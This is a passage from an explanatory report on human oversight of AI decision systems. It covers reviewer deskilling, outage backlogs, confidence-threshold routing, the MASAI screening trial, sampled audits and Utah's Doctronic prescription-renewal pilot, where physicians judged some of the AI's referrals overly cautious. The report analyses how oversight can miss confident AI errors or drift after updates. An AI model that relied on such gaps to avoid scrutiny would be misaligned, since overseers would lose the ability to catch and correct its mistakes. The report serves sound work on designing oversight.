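The longest study is also reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one centre, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). However, the team included developers of the AI system, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely than the Polish result did alone, but they do not rule out a temporary loss that would matter in an outage.

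### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots are a closer match for reviewers, because their job includes checking a computer's work. The flight computer steers the aircraft along a planned route, and pilots must confirm each new course against a chart. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with various systems switched off.

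The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automation off. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that the computer normally handled. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment, only one finished without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after breaking off a landing, although the correct one was printed on the chart.

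Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what. When the altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots never checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until they set off a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling, and half of them set it off four or more times.

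Years of supervising a navigation computer did not keep most of these pilots good at navigating. Casner and colleagues think paying close attention might have preserved the skill, because pilots who reported more stray thoughts during the flight made more navigation errors. But a pilot whose mind wanders may navigate badly regardless of how he has spent his career. The researchers had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much anyone had forgotten. They called for research on whether active monitoring preserves skill.

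Manual control skills can fade as well. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Pilots may not notice the decline. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots perform five basic manoeuvres without automation, and on all five they flew below the standard for an airline licence while believing they were still highly skilled. An organisation therefore can't rely on its reviewers' own judgement of whether they are ready to take over.

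### Is approving an answer good practice for producing one?

Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray and the screen already shows the AI's finding, a small collapsed lung on the left. She looks at the left lung and decides whether she agrees. If she has to record her own reading before she sees the AI's, she must search both lungs, decide which shadows matter and commit to an answer. Working without AI takes the same effort but gives her nothing to compare her answer with.

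In an outage she would have to search and decide for herself, which approving the AI's answers lets her skip. Judging first is probably the best of the three as practice, because she does the whole task and, if the AI is right 99% of the time, its answer gives her fast and reliable feedback. But she may search less carefully because she knows that answer is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which doctors were worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Some sessions without AI would show whether she can do the work alone.

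All of this is inference, because none of the studies of doctors or pilots compared people who approve answers with people who produce them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, bases its findings on nine main studies, and only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided skill after they had used AI. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians' own first judgments held up, but 40 recordings are far too few to show what happens over years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks when a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts would lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out, but nobody has measured this.

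Researchers could test whether mandatory review preserves skill by adapting the experiment in *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*. All participants first planned a flight by hand. For the next three tasks, one group worked by hand, another used automation, and a third alternated between the two. Everyone then worked by hand again. The adapted experiment would need one group that approves finished plans and another that makes its own plan before seeing the computer's. It would also need to run for months, since a reviewer's skill could last for weeks and then fade.

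### Twenty-five reviewers, 10,000 cases

Even reviewers who lost no skill could replace only a small part of a fast AI system's output. Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a day. A reviewer can check 400 AI outputs a day, so the office employs 25 reviewers. Without the AI, each reviewer can decide 50 cases a day. If the AI fails, the 25 reviewers can decide 1,250 cases a day, or 12.5% of the load, leaving 8,750 waiting. The office would need 200 reviewers to keep up.

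After a three-day outage, 26,250 cases would be waiting. The reviewers' normal hours are already full, so even if they worked 10% longer once the system returned, they would need more than five weeks to clear the backlog.

Better checking tools make review more efficient but leave an office less prepared for an AI failure, because it needs fewer reviewers. If a new tool let each reviewer check 800 outputs a day, the office would need only 13 reviewers, who together could decide 650 cases a day without the AI.

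The office therefore needs a rule for which cases come first. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 are urgent. If the 25 reviewers took cases in order of arrival, they would decide only about 100 of the urgent ones on the first day. If they took urgent cases first, they could decide all 800 that day and still have time for 450 others. If the AI system normally sorts the cases, clerks need a rule they can apply without it. They could look for a simple fact on the form, such as whether a patient is in intensive care or a claimant has no other income.

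The rule should also cover the people who have to wait. A benefits office can keep paying them until someone decides their cases. An emergency department can use a formula that a nurse can calculate on paper, such as the Glasgow-Blatchford score for bleeding. Some work can stop for a few days, and an office that does only that kind of work hardly needs a fallback.

### Cheaper ways to stay ready

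To decide the 800 urgent cases, the office needs 16 people who are good at the work, plus a few to cover holidays and illness. Instead of spending their days approving AI outputs, they could practise unaided one day a week and spend the other four on work that needs a person anyway, such as hearing appeals, as long as they could drop that work in an emergency.

If each person costs $400 a day, 25 full-time reviewers cost $2.5 million a year. One day of practice a week for 16 people costs about $320,000. Either group could cover the urgent cases in an outage, and the smaller one would get better practice. Nobody knows whether one day a week is enough. But recent practice has been found to matter more to pilots than total experience, which suggests that it's better to have a few people practise often than to spread the practice thinly across many.

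Practice on live cases can harm the people whose cases are used. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by eight percentage points, though many observational studies have found no such benefit. If the trial figure holds in ordinary clinics, about eight of every 100 patients examined without AI would go home with an adenoma that AI would have helped the doctor find. Practice with scans and files needn't carry this risk, because the AI can check the answer before it takes effect.

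In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI nearly half of the time, far more than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular live practice without it wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such practice but also want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline.

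Staff may avoid practice if it makes them look bad. In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, pilots report that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on ordinary flights. Some also fear that flight-monitoring software will record any deviation. Reviewers whose managers track their speed and errors would have the same reason to leave the AI on, so managers shouldn't count practice sessions against them.

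Simulators avoid the risk to patients and claimants. In office work, a simulator could be little more than a folder of old cases whose correct answers are now known, with extra cases that are rare or difficult. It would mainly require staff time. But practice on familiar problems may not prepare people for new ones. In Casner's experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that the training covered only a few well-known faults. Bainbridge had pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

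An outage drill tests things that individual practice can't, such as whether staff can open the records without the AI system, whether they agree on which cases are urgent, and how long they take to get started. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. In the example office, the AI could keep working in the background during a one-hour drill and release its answers afterwards, so the drill would take about 25 hours of staff time and cause a short delay. Drills don't need a separate study to prove that they work, because each one directly measures how many cases people can decide. Waymo might have discovered in a simulated power cut, before the real one in San Francisco, that its cars could ask for more help than its remote workers could give.

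A second AI system is the only one of these options that could handle all 10,000 cases at once. It doesn't have to be as accurate as the first. If it were wrong in 3% of cases instead of 1%, the office would make 300 errors a day during an outage instead of 100, but it wouldn't leave 8,750 people waiting. The second system would need a different developer, different training data and a different computing supplier, or the same fault might disable both. Keeping an old version of the first system is cheaper and protects against a bad update, but it would probably do badly on the same unfamiliar cases. A second system also wouldn't keep people in practice, and the office would still need someone who can work out which system is right when their answers differ.

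### New experts

All the experienced doctors and pilots in these studies learned mostly by doing the work themselves, which someone starting today may never have to do. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment their results without it were no better than before they had used it, so there was no clear sign that they had learned from using it. A modest lasting benefit could have gone unnoticed, because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

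Okumura's study suggests that AI may mainly improve the skills of doctors who least need the help. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster after AI was introduced, including in examinations without it, while weaker ones didn't improve significantly. The editorial on the study recommends extra feedback and teaching for the weaker group.

Trainees also need many ordinary cases. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research that put the experience needed to detect adenomas adequately at 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women. A trainee who sees only the cases that are difficult for an AI system may never learn what a normal bowel looks like, and so may not recognise an abnormal one. In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov proposed that trainees have regular sessions with the AI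 off and structured tests of their competence.

An institution would have to set aside only a small share of its cases to train new experts. If the 16 experts in the example office each stay for 20 years, the office has to train about four new people every five years. Suppose each trainee needs to decide 5,000 routine cases, answering before seeing the AI's answer and then discussing the mistakes with an expert. Training would then use about 4,000 of the office's 2.5 million cases a year, or fewer than one in 600. At 50 cases a day, each trainee would need 100 working days, and an expert would need time to teach them.

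The office could skip this training for ten years without noticing an effect, because its existing experts could still cover an outage. Once they retired, it would have nobody to take over from the AI or teach the next group.

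## Selective review: sending people only some of the cases

A reviewer who checks every output of a good AI system spends most of her time on answers that were already right. Selective review lets the system decide most cases and gives people only the ones where they are likely to do better than the system. This can improve on a very accurate system even if the people are less accurate overall, but only if the organization can identify those cases in advance.

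### Setting a threshold

In the usual method, the system gives an answer for each case and a confidence score for how likely that answer is to be right. If the score is above a threshold, the answer takes effect. Otherwise a person decides the case.

To choose the threshold, the office needs old cases with known answers that the developer didn't use to build the system. The system and the caseworkers each decide all of them separately. Suppose the results for 10,000 benefit claims are:

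| AI confidence | Claims | Errors by the AI | Errors by caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 640 (8%) |
| 80% to 95% | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 180 (12%) |
| Below 80% | 500 | 170 (34%) | 100 (20%) |
| All claims | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 920 (9.2%) |

The caseworkers do better than the AI only when its confidence is below 80%, so the office should set the threshold there. Errors then fall from 400 to 330, and people decide only 500 claims. If they also decided the middle group, errors would rise to 360. The caseworkers prevent one error for about every seven claims they decide, so the arrangement is worthwhile if an average error does more harm than seven decisions cost.

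The scores don't have to be accurate percentages, as long as errors are more common among claims with lower scores. If the office tries dozens of thresholds on the same claims and keeps the best one, some of its apparent success will be luck. It should choose the threshold using half of the claims and measure the result on the other, held-out half.

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well people would do on a particular case. Suppose the system has 75% confidence in its decisions on two claims, one from a self-employed plumber and one involving a foreign pension. Caseworkers correctly decide 90% of claims like the plumber's, but only 60% of those involving foreign pensions. A threshold of 80% sends both claims to caseworkers, although the system is more likely than they are to be right about the pension.

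A method called learning to defer also predicts where the person will do better. The developer trains the system on past cases that include both people's decisions and the right answers. The system would then send only the plumber's claim to a caseworker. It could also send her a claim on which it was 90% confident if people nearly always get that kind right. However, the method needs many past human decisions, and its predictions become outdated when the staff change or improve.

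### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a confidence threshold on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI system searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating the process 50 times. The researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that reached it as its confidence. Online participants, who weren't professional fact-checkers, judged the same sentences without AI help.

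The participants were right 75.1% of the time individually, against 87.7% for the AI system. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who judged each sentence raised their accuracy to 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority did better than the system:

| | AI | Majority of participants |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
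| 280 low-confidence sentences | 60.5% | 71.3% |

Using the participants' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the system's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, significantly better than the system alone. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the measured gain is probably a little too high. A range of other thresholds also gave better accuracy than the system alone, so the whole gain is unlikely to be luck.

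The improvement was small for the amount of work. The 280 sentences took roughly 1,500 individual judgments and yielded about 30 more correct verdicts, or one for every 50 judgments. That much work would be hard to justify for checking ordinary chatbot answers, but reasonable if each error could send someone to prison.

### What to show the person

Once a case reaches a person, the office has to decide whether to show her the AI's answer. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues showed new groups of participants different parts of the system's work on the low-confidence sentences. When the system's verdict was correct, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

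People who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict did even better when the system was right, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The system was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Selective review with the search results and quotations reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many participants had taken part before. In a later round, participants were right 82.7% of the time without help, and showing them the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Also showing them the verdict and its confidence made them less accurate. An office that tests its screen design on new staff should therefore test it again a year later.

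*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a general method for deciding when to automate and when to withhold the AI's answer. The office first checks that the AI's estimates of the probability that a statement is true are accurate on average. It then shows people these estimates and records how often they are right at each level. A program that follows a 90% estimate will be right 90% of the time, so if people who see "90%" are right only 85% of the time, the office should automate those cases.

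They tried this with statements based on Wikipedia, an early version of GPT-4o without internet access, and participants who could search the web. When the model's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they added a lot. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. A second experiment compared several arrangements:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
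| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

If people must decide every case, the office should show them the AI's estimate. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was certain than when it was 50%, but the accuracy lost through this reduced effort was too small to outweigh the value of the information. With selective review, showing the estimate on the uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. An office could withhold it with almost no loss of accuracy, and its staff would get practice in deciding unaided.

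Radiologists may be a stronger case for withholding the AI's prediction. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and two co-authors, which found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also ignored the overlap in evidence described earlier. Unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was best to assign cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

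### A trial with 105,934 women

The largest test of selective review in medicine is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports the main results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

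The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, so counting them takes up to two years.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

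ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The margin of error runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces them. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

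The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years in the control group. Finding them early may have made treatment easier for some women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

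An earlier analysis found that the arrangement cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, a large reduction for a service short of radiologists, and there was no sign of worse results. The trial tested whether AI could often replace the second reader. At least one radiologist still read every image, so it didn't test whether AI could clear low-risk scans alone. Gommers told ecancer that the study doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals.

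To judge whether AI could work alone, a hospital would need to know how many cancers the single reader found among the low-scoring scans, and how many healthy women she called back unnecessarily. It would also have to separate what she found herself from what the system had marked.

### Two people and a machine

An office can use the tiebreaker arrangement mentioned earlier instead of confidence. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree.

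*Beyond AI advice* compared this with giving people AI advice on ten existing datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The tiebreaker arrangement was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It overturned fewer of the AI's correct answers, which outweighed the harm from letting more of the wrong ones through. However, the researchers only simulated the arrangement, by pairing judgments that people had already made alone, so the study can't show how people would behave if they knew that a colleague might decide the case.

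Beating AI advice isn't the same as beating the AI. If everyone's errors are unrelated and the two people are equally accurate, the arrangement is a majority vote of three. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*. The vote then beats the AI alone only if

(*p*/(1 − *p*))² > *q*/(1 − *q*)

People must be right more than 75% of the time to improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, and more than about 91% of the time if the AI is right 99% of the time. The requirement is higher in practice because people and AI find some of the same cases difficult. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the tiebreaker sided with the AI more than half the time.

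The arrangement also takes more work than mandatory review. One person judges every case, and across the ten datasets a second person had to judge 20% to 49% of them. It makes most sense where two people already decide every case, as in breast screening. A service could have junior staff judge first and save its best experts for the disagreements. Unlike with a confidence threshold, a person can also catch errors that the AI is confident about.

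### Sending part of a case

People don't always need to look at a whole case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. An AI model scored all ten, and a formula chose which ones a person should judge. With human judgments on three aspects, the researchers could predict a paper's average review score almost as well as with human judgments on all ten.

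The formula favors human review of aspects where the AI gives almost every paper the same score and misses differences that affect the decision. These aren't always the aspects on which people and the AI disagree most. If the AI scores every paper's originality two points too high, for example, the office can just subtract two points. A benefits office could apply this by having the system check a claimant's age and address while a caseworker looks only at her income.

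The result probably overstates how well the method works. Tan and colleagues had no separate human scores for the ten aspects, so they used an AI model to extract them from written reviews by people who had read the whole paper. A reviewer who looked only at the evidence might make worse judgments.

### Where routing fails

The most serious weakness of a confidence threshold is that confident errors never reach a person. In the DeepMind study, the AI system made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences above the threshold. Even perfect reviewers would have left those errors in place. Some of the worst failures are of this kind. Robodebt's program divided each claimant's annual income by 26, which produced an exact figure for everyone and no sign that any figure was doubtful.

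An office can reduce this danger with rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence. It could send people every claim with irregular pay, every decision to stop a benefit, and a small random sample of cases in which the AI reports high confidence. But it can write such rules only for dangers it has thought of, and random checks will miss most individual errors.

A threshold can also stop working while the number of cases it sends to people stays the same. In the example of 10,000 claims, suppose a factory closes and the system's error rate on its most confident claims rises from 1% to 4%, or from 80 errors to 320. Caseworkers still receive their usual 500 claims and see nothing wrong. A new version of the system can cause the same problem if it gives higher scores than the old one, so the office should set the threshold again after each update.

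If confidence falls instead, more cases go to reviewers. In the DeepMind study, 280 sentences had confidence of 62% or lower, but 611 had 75% or lower, so a modest overall fall in confidence could have doubled the reviewers' work. If the office lowers the threshold to cope, the system will decide cases that people would have decided better.

The selected cases may also take people longer to review than a mix that includes easy ones, so an office that sends people 15% of its cases may need more than 15% of its staff to review them. It also can't assume that reviewers will be as accurate on these cases as they are on average. The participants' majority verdict was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those the threshold selected.

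Reviewers can stay alert more easily when they see only hard cases, because errors are more common among them. The DeepMind system was wrong on about 12% of all sentences but 40% of those it would have sent to people. But reviewers need to know how the system selected their cases. A radiologist who believes she is seeing ordinary scans will expect too little cancer, but she can adjust if she knows that the system has removed the easy ones.

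### Do people still do better on any cases?

As AI improves, the cases worth sending to people may become too few to justify the effort of finding them. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o in their experiment. They assumed people would respond to its estimates as participants had responded to GPT-4o's in 2024.

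| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective review | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Having people decide every statement would raise accuracy slightly with the older model but lower it by more than three points with the newer one, because people would too often override correct answers. Selective review avoids that loss, but its gain over the AI alone falls from 2.3 points with the older model to 0.4 with the newer one. People would decide about 35 statements for each error they prevented, up from about 20.

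Even that small gain is uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels. If that share is typical, about 8% of all statements have a label problem, which is far more than the 0.4-point gain. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have kept a larger advantage.

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain useful because an AI system that is better overall may still do badly on some problems. They add that people are right by definition about what they want. That is a good reason to ask a patient which treatment she prefers, but it doesn't help decide whether her scan shows a tumour.

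People probably keep an advantage for longer when they know something the AI doesn't. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent evidence even when both rely on the same facts. In their model, whether working together helps or harms depends on how much the person's knowledge overlaps with the AI's and how capable the AI is. A caseworker who reads the same file as a much better system may have nothing to add, even when the system is uncertain. But if she can phone the claimant's employer, she may be able to settle the case. An office could therefore choose cases for review by whether a person can find out something new, as well as by the system's confidence.

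An office that sends people only some of the cases would still have to check that they do better than the AI system on those cases, and this gets harder as their advantage shrinks. The estimates for Sol imply that people would be right about three percentage points more often than the model on the statements they received. To detect a difference that small reliably, the office would need several thousand such cases decided by both people and the model, with a trustworthy answer for each. At 500 hard cases a year, that could take most of a decade, and the office would probably have replaced the AI system several times by then.

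## Sampled audits: what checking a fraction of decisions can show

Selective review leaves an AI system's confident errors in place, so an office that uses this kind of review needs another way to learn how many there are. One way is a sampled audit, in which staff draw some of last month's decisions at random, work out the right answer to each, and estimate the system's error rate, *e*, from the share that were wrong. The audit corrects few errors directly because it covers few cases. It mainly helps the office decide whether to leave the system alone, repair it, or have people approve every decision again.

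### How to run an audit

The office first has to decide what counts as an error. Suppose an AI system renews a blood-pressure prescription for 90 days, even though the patient's last kidney test was two years ago. One doctor might call that a mistake, while another would renew the drug and order a test. Unless the office settles such questions in advance, the error rate will depend on which doctor does the audit. Auditors should also record how serious each error is, so that ten trivial ones don't outweigh one dangerous dose.

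The sample has to come from all decisions, not just those people appeal, because appeals leave out mistakes that nobody notices or wants to reverse.

The auditor should decide each case from the original records without seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise automation bias could lead her to overlook many of the errors she is supposed to count. Some of the differences between her answers and the AI's will be her mistakes, especially if she is less accurate than the AI. When the two answers differ, another expert can choose between them without knowing which is which.

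The office should also choose a limit before it sees the results, and decide what it will do if errors reach that limit. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad month. Suppose it is content with an error rate of 0.5% but would want to stop a system with a rate of 2%. Chance affects how many errors turn up in a sample, so a small audit will often give the wrong signal:

| Cases audited | Errors that trigger action | Chance of a false alarm at 0.5% | Chance of missing a rate of 2% |
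|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 or more | 19% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10 or more | 3% | 0.5% |

### What a clean sample can rule out

If auditors find no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. This is the error rate *e* at which the chance of finding no errors, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, falls to 5%.

| Cases audited, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
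|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One error among the 300 cases would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A fairly small audit can therefore show that a system makes few ordinary mistakes, but showing that it almost never makes a fatal mistake would require an enormous audit.

The bound depends on the number of cases sampled and hardly at all on the total number of decisions, unless the sample is a large share of that total. Three hundred clean cases are about as informative for an office that decides a million cases a month as for one that decides 10,000. But a clinic with only 400 cases a month would have to check more than half of them to rule out an error rate of 1%.

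Auditing a fixed percentage can also miss a small group of bad decisions. Suppose a fault affects 20 of 10,000 cases and the office audits a random 5%. Each faulty case has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the fault affects 20 new cases every month, the chance of having missed them all falls to 13% after two months and 5% after three, by which time the fault has affected 60 people. When an audit catches the fault, it will typically find only one or two cases, which the office could easily dismiss as isolated mistakes.

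### Checking risky groups more often

An office that already knows where errors would be most likely or most harmful can draw more cases from those groups. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, the AI system got 60% of claims from people with irregular pay wrong, but only 1% of the rest. An office that could audit 500 claims might divide them like this:

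| | All claims | Simple random sample | Stratified sample | Errors expected in stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pay | 200 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Regular pay | 9,800 | 490 | 400 | 4 |

With the simple random sample, the office would probably find about six errors among ten irregular-pay claims, which is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. With 100 such claims, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%.

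To estimate the error rate from the stratified sample, the office has to weight each result by the number of claims it represents. Each irregular-pay claim in the sample represents two claims, and each regular-pay claim represents 24.5. The sample has 60 errors in irregular-pay claims and 4 in regular-pay claims, so the estimate is 60 × 2 + 4 × 24.5 = 218 errors in 10,000 claims, or 2.2%, which is the true rate. Dividing the 64 errors by the 500 claims sampled would wrongly give 12.8%.

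Stratified sampling helps only with groups someone has thought to separate. The office should still sample the remaining decisions at random, since an unexpected fault would appear there.

### More time for fewer cases

Reviewing 10,000 cases for three minutes each takes 500 hours. Auditing 500 of them for half an hour each takes 250 hours. In half an hour, an auditor can ask a claimant for payslips or phone an employer, and so find errors that can't be seen in the file.

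The audit does much less for the people in this month's cases. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a 5% audit will include about five of the 100 errors, and the people affected by the other 95 get no direct help. Even so, the reviewer in the earlier examples would have left 248 errors after checking every case. If the five errors reveal a fault that causes half of the total, fixing it would prevent about 50 errors a month from then on.

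Auditing a sample saves more time as the number of cases grows. At 100,000 cases a month, full review would take 5,000 hours, while an audit of 500 cases would still take 250 hours.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual move from mandatory review to sampled audits. Doctronic, a health technology company, has built an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. Patients prove their identity, photograph their pill bottles and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system checks pharmacy records, then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The pilot covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances and injections.

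State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but Utah agreed not to enforce the relevant rules during the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | What physicians check | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every decision for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
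| Two | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI could handle that class alone. The agreement's first phase is less strict, requiring only 250 patients in total.

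The difference is large for drugs that few patients take. The agreement's list includes four drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, about five of the first 250 would ask for one of those four. Five cases without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 45% for these drugs, while 250 such cases would lower the upper bound to 1.2%.

The agreement also lacks the kind of limit described earlier. It lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach before physicians check less. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises that the system must first demonstrate "consistent safety", which leaves officials to decide what is consistent enough.

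Setting the number of checks as a percentage of renewals is also a weakness of the third phase. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would check 50 to 100 of them, and even if they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3% to 6%. At 20,000 renewals a month, the same rule would lower that bound to between 0.15% and 0.3%. Requiring a minimum number of checks, with extra checks for the riskiest drugs, would give the state better evidence while the program is small.

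### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still checking everything. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then looked at those cases. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

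| AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that Doctronic judged the disagreements it had reported to be minor-to-moderate risk at worst, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

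The 97% figure is less informative than it looks because the second physician checked only cases in which the first had asked for more information. That check could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A second review of the 655 approvals would probably have produced some objections too.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were not blinded to the AI's recommendations. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way to know. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small and reports that the state has begun an independent review.

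That review would be more useful if doctors judged a random sample of cases using the patients' full medical records, without seeing the AI's recommendation. It could also include renewals from ordinary clinics for comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. If so, even a 3% rate of doubtful renewals might be no worse than normal care, but finding out would require auditing both.

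The results also apply only to the system as it was in those months. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, after physicians found some of its referrals overly cautious. Many of those 87 patients would benefit, but the company would need a new sample to find out whether the change also let through some of the 193 cases that did need a physician.

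Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar, raises a related concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary. TechTarget reports that she warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if the AI's errors injure patients.

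### The medical board's objection

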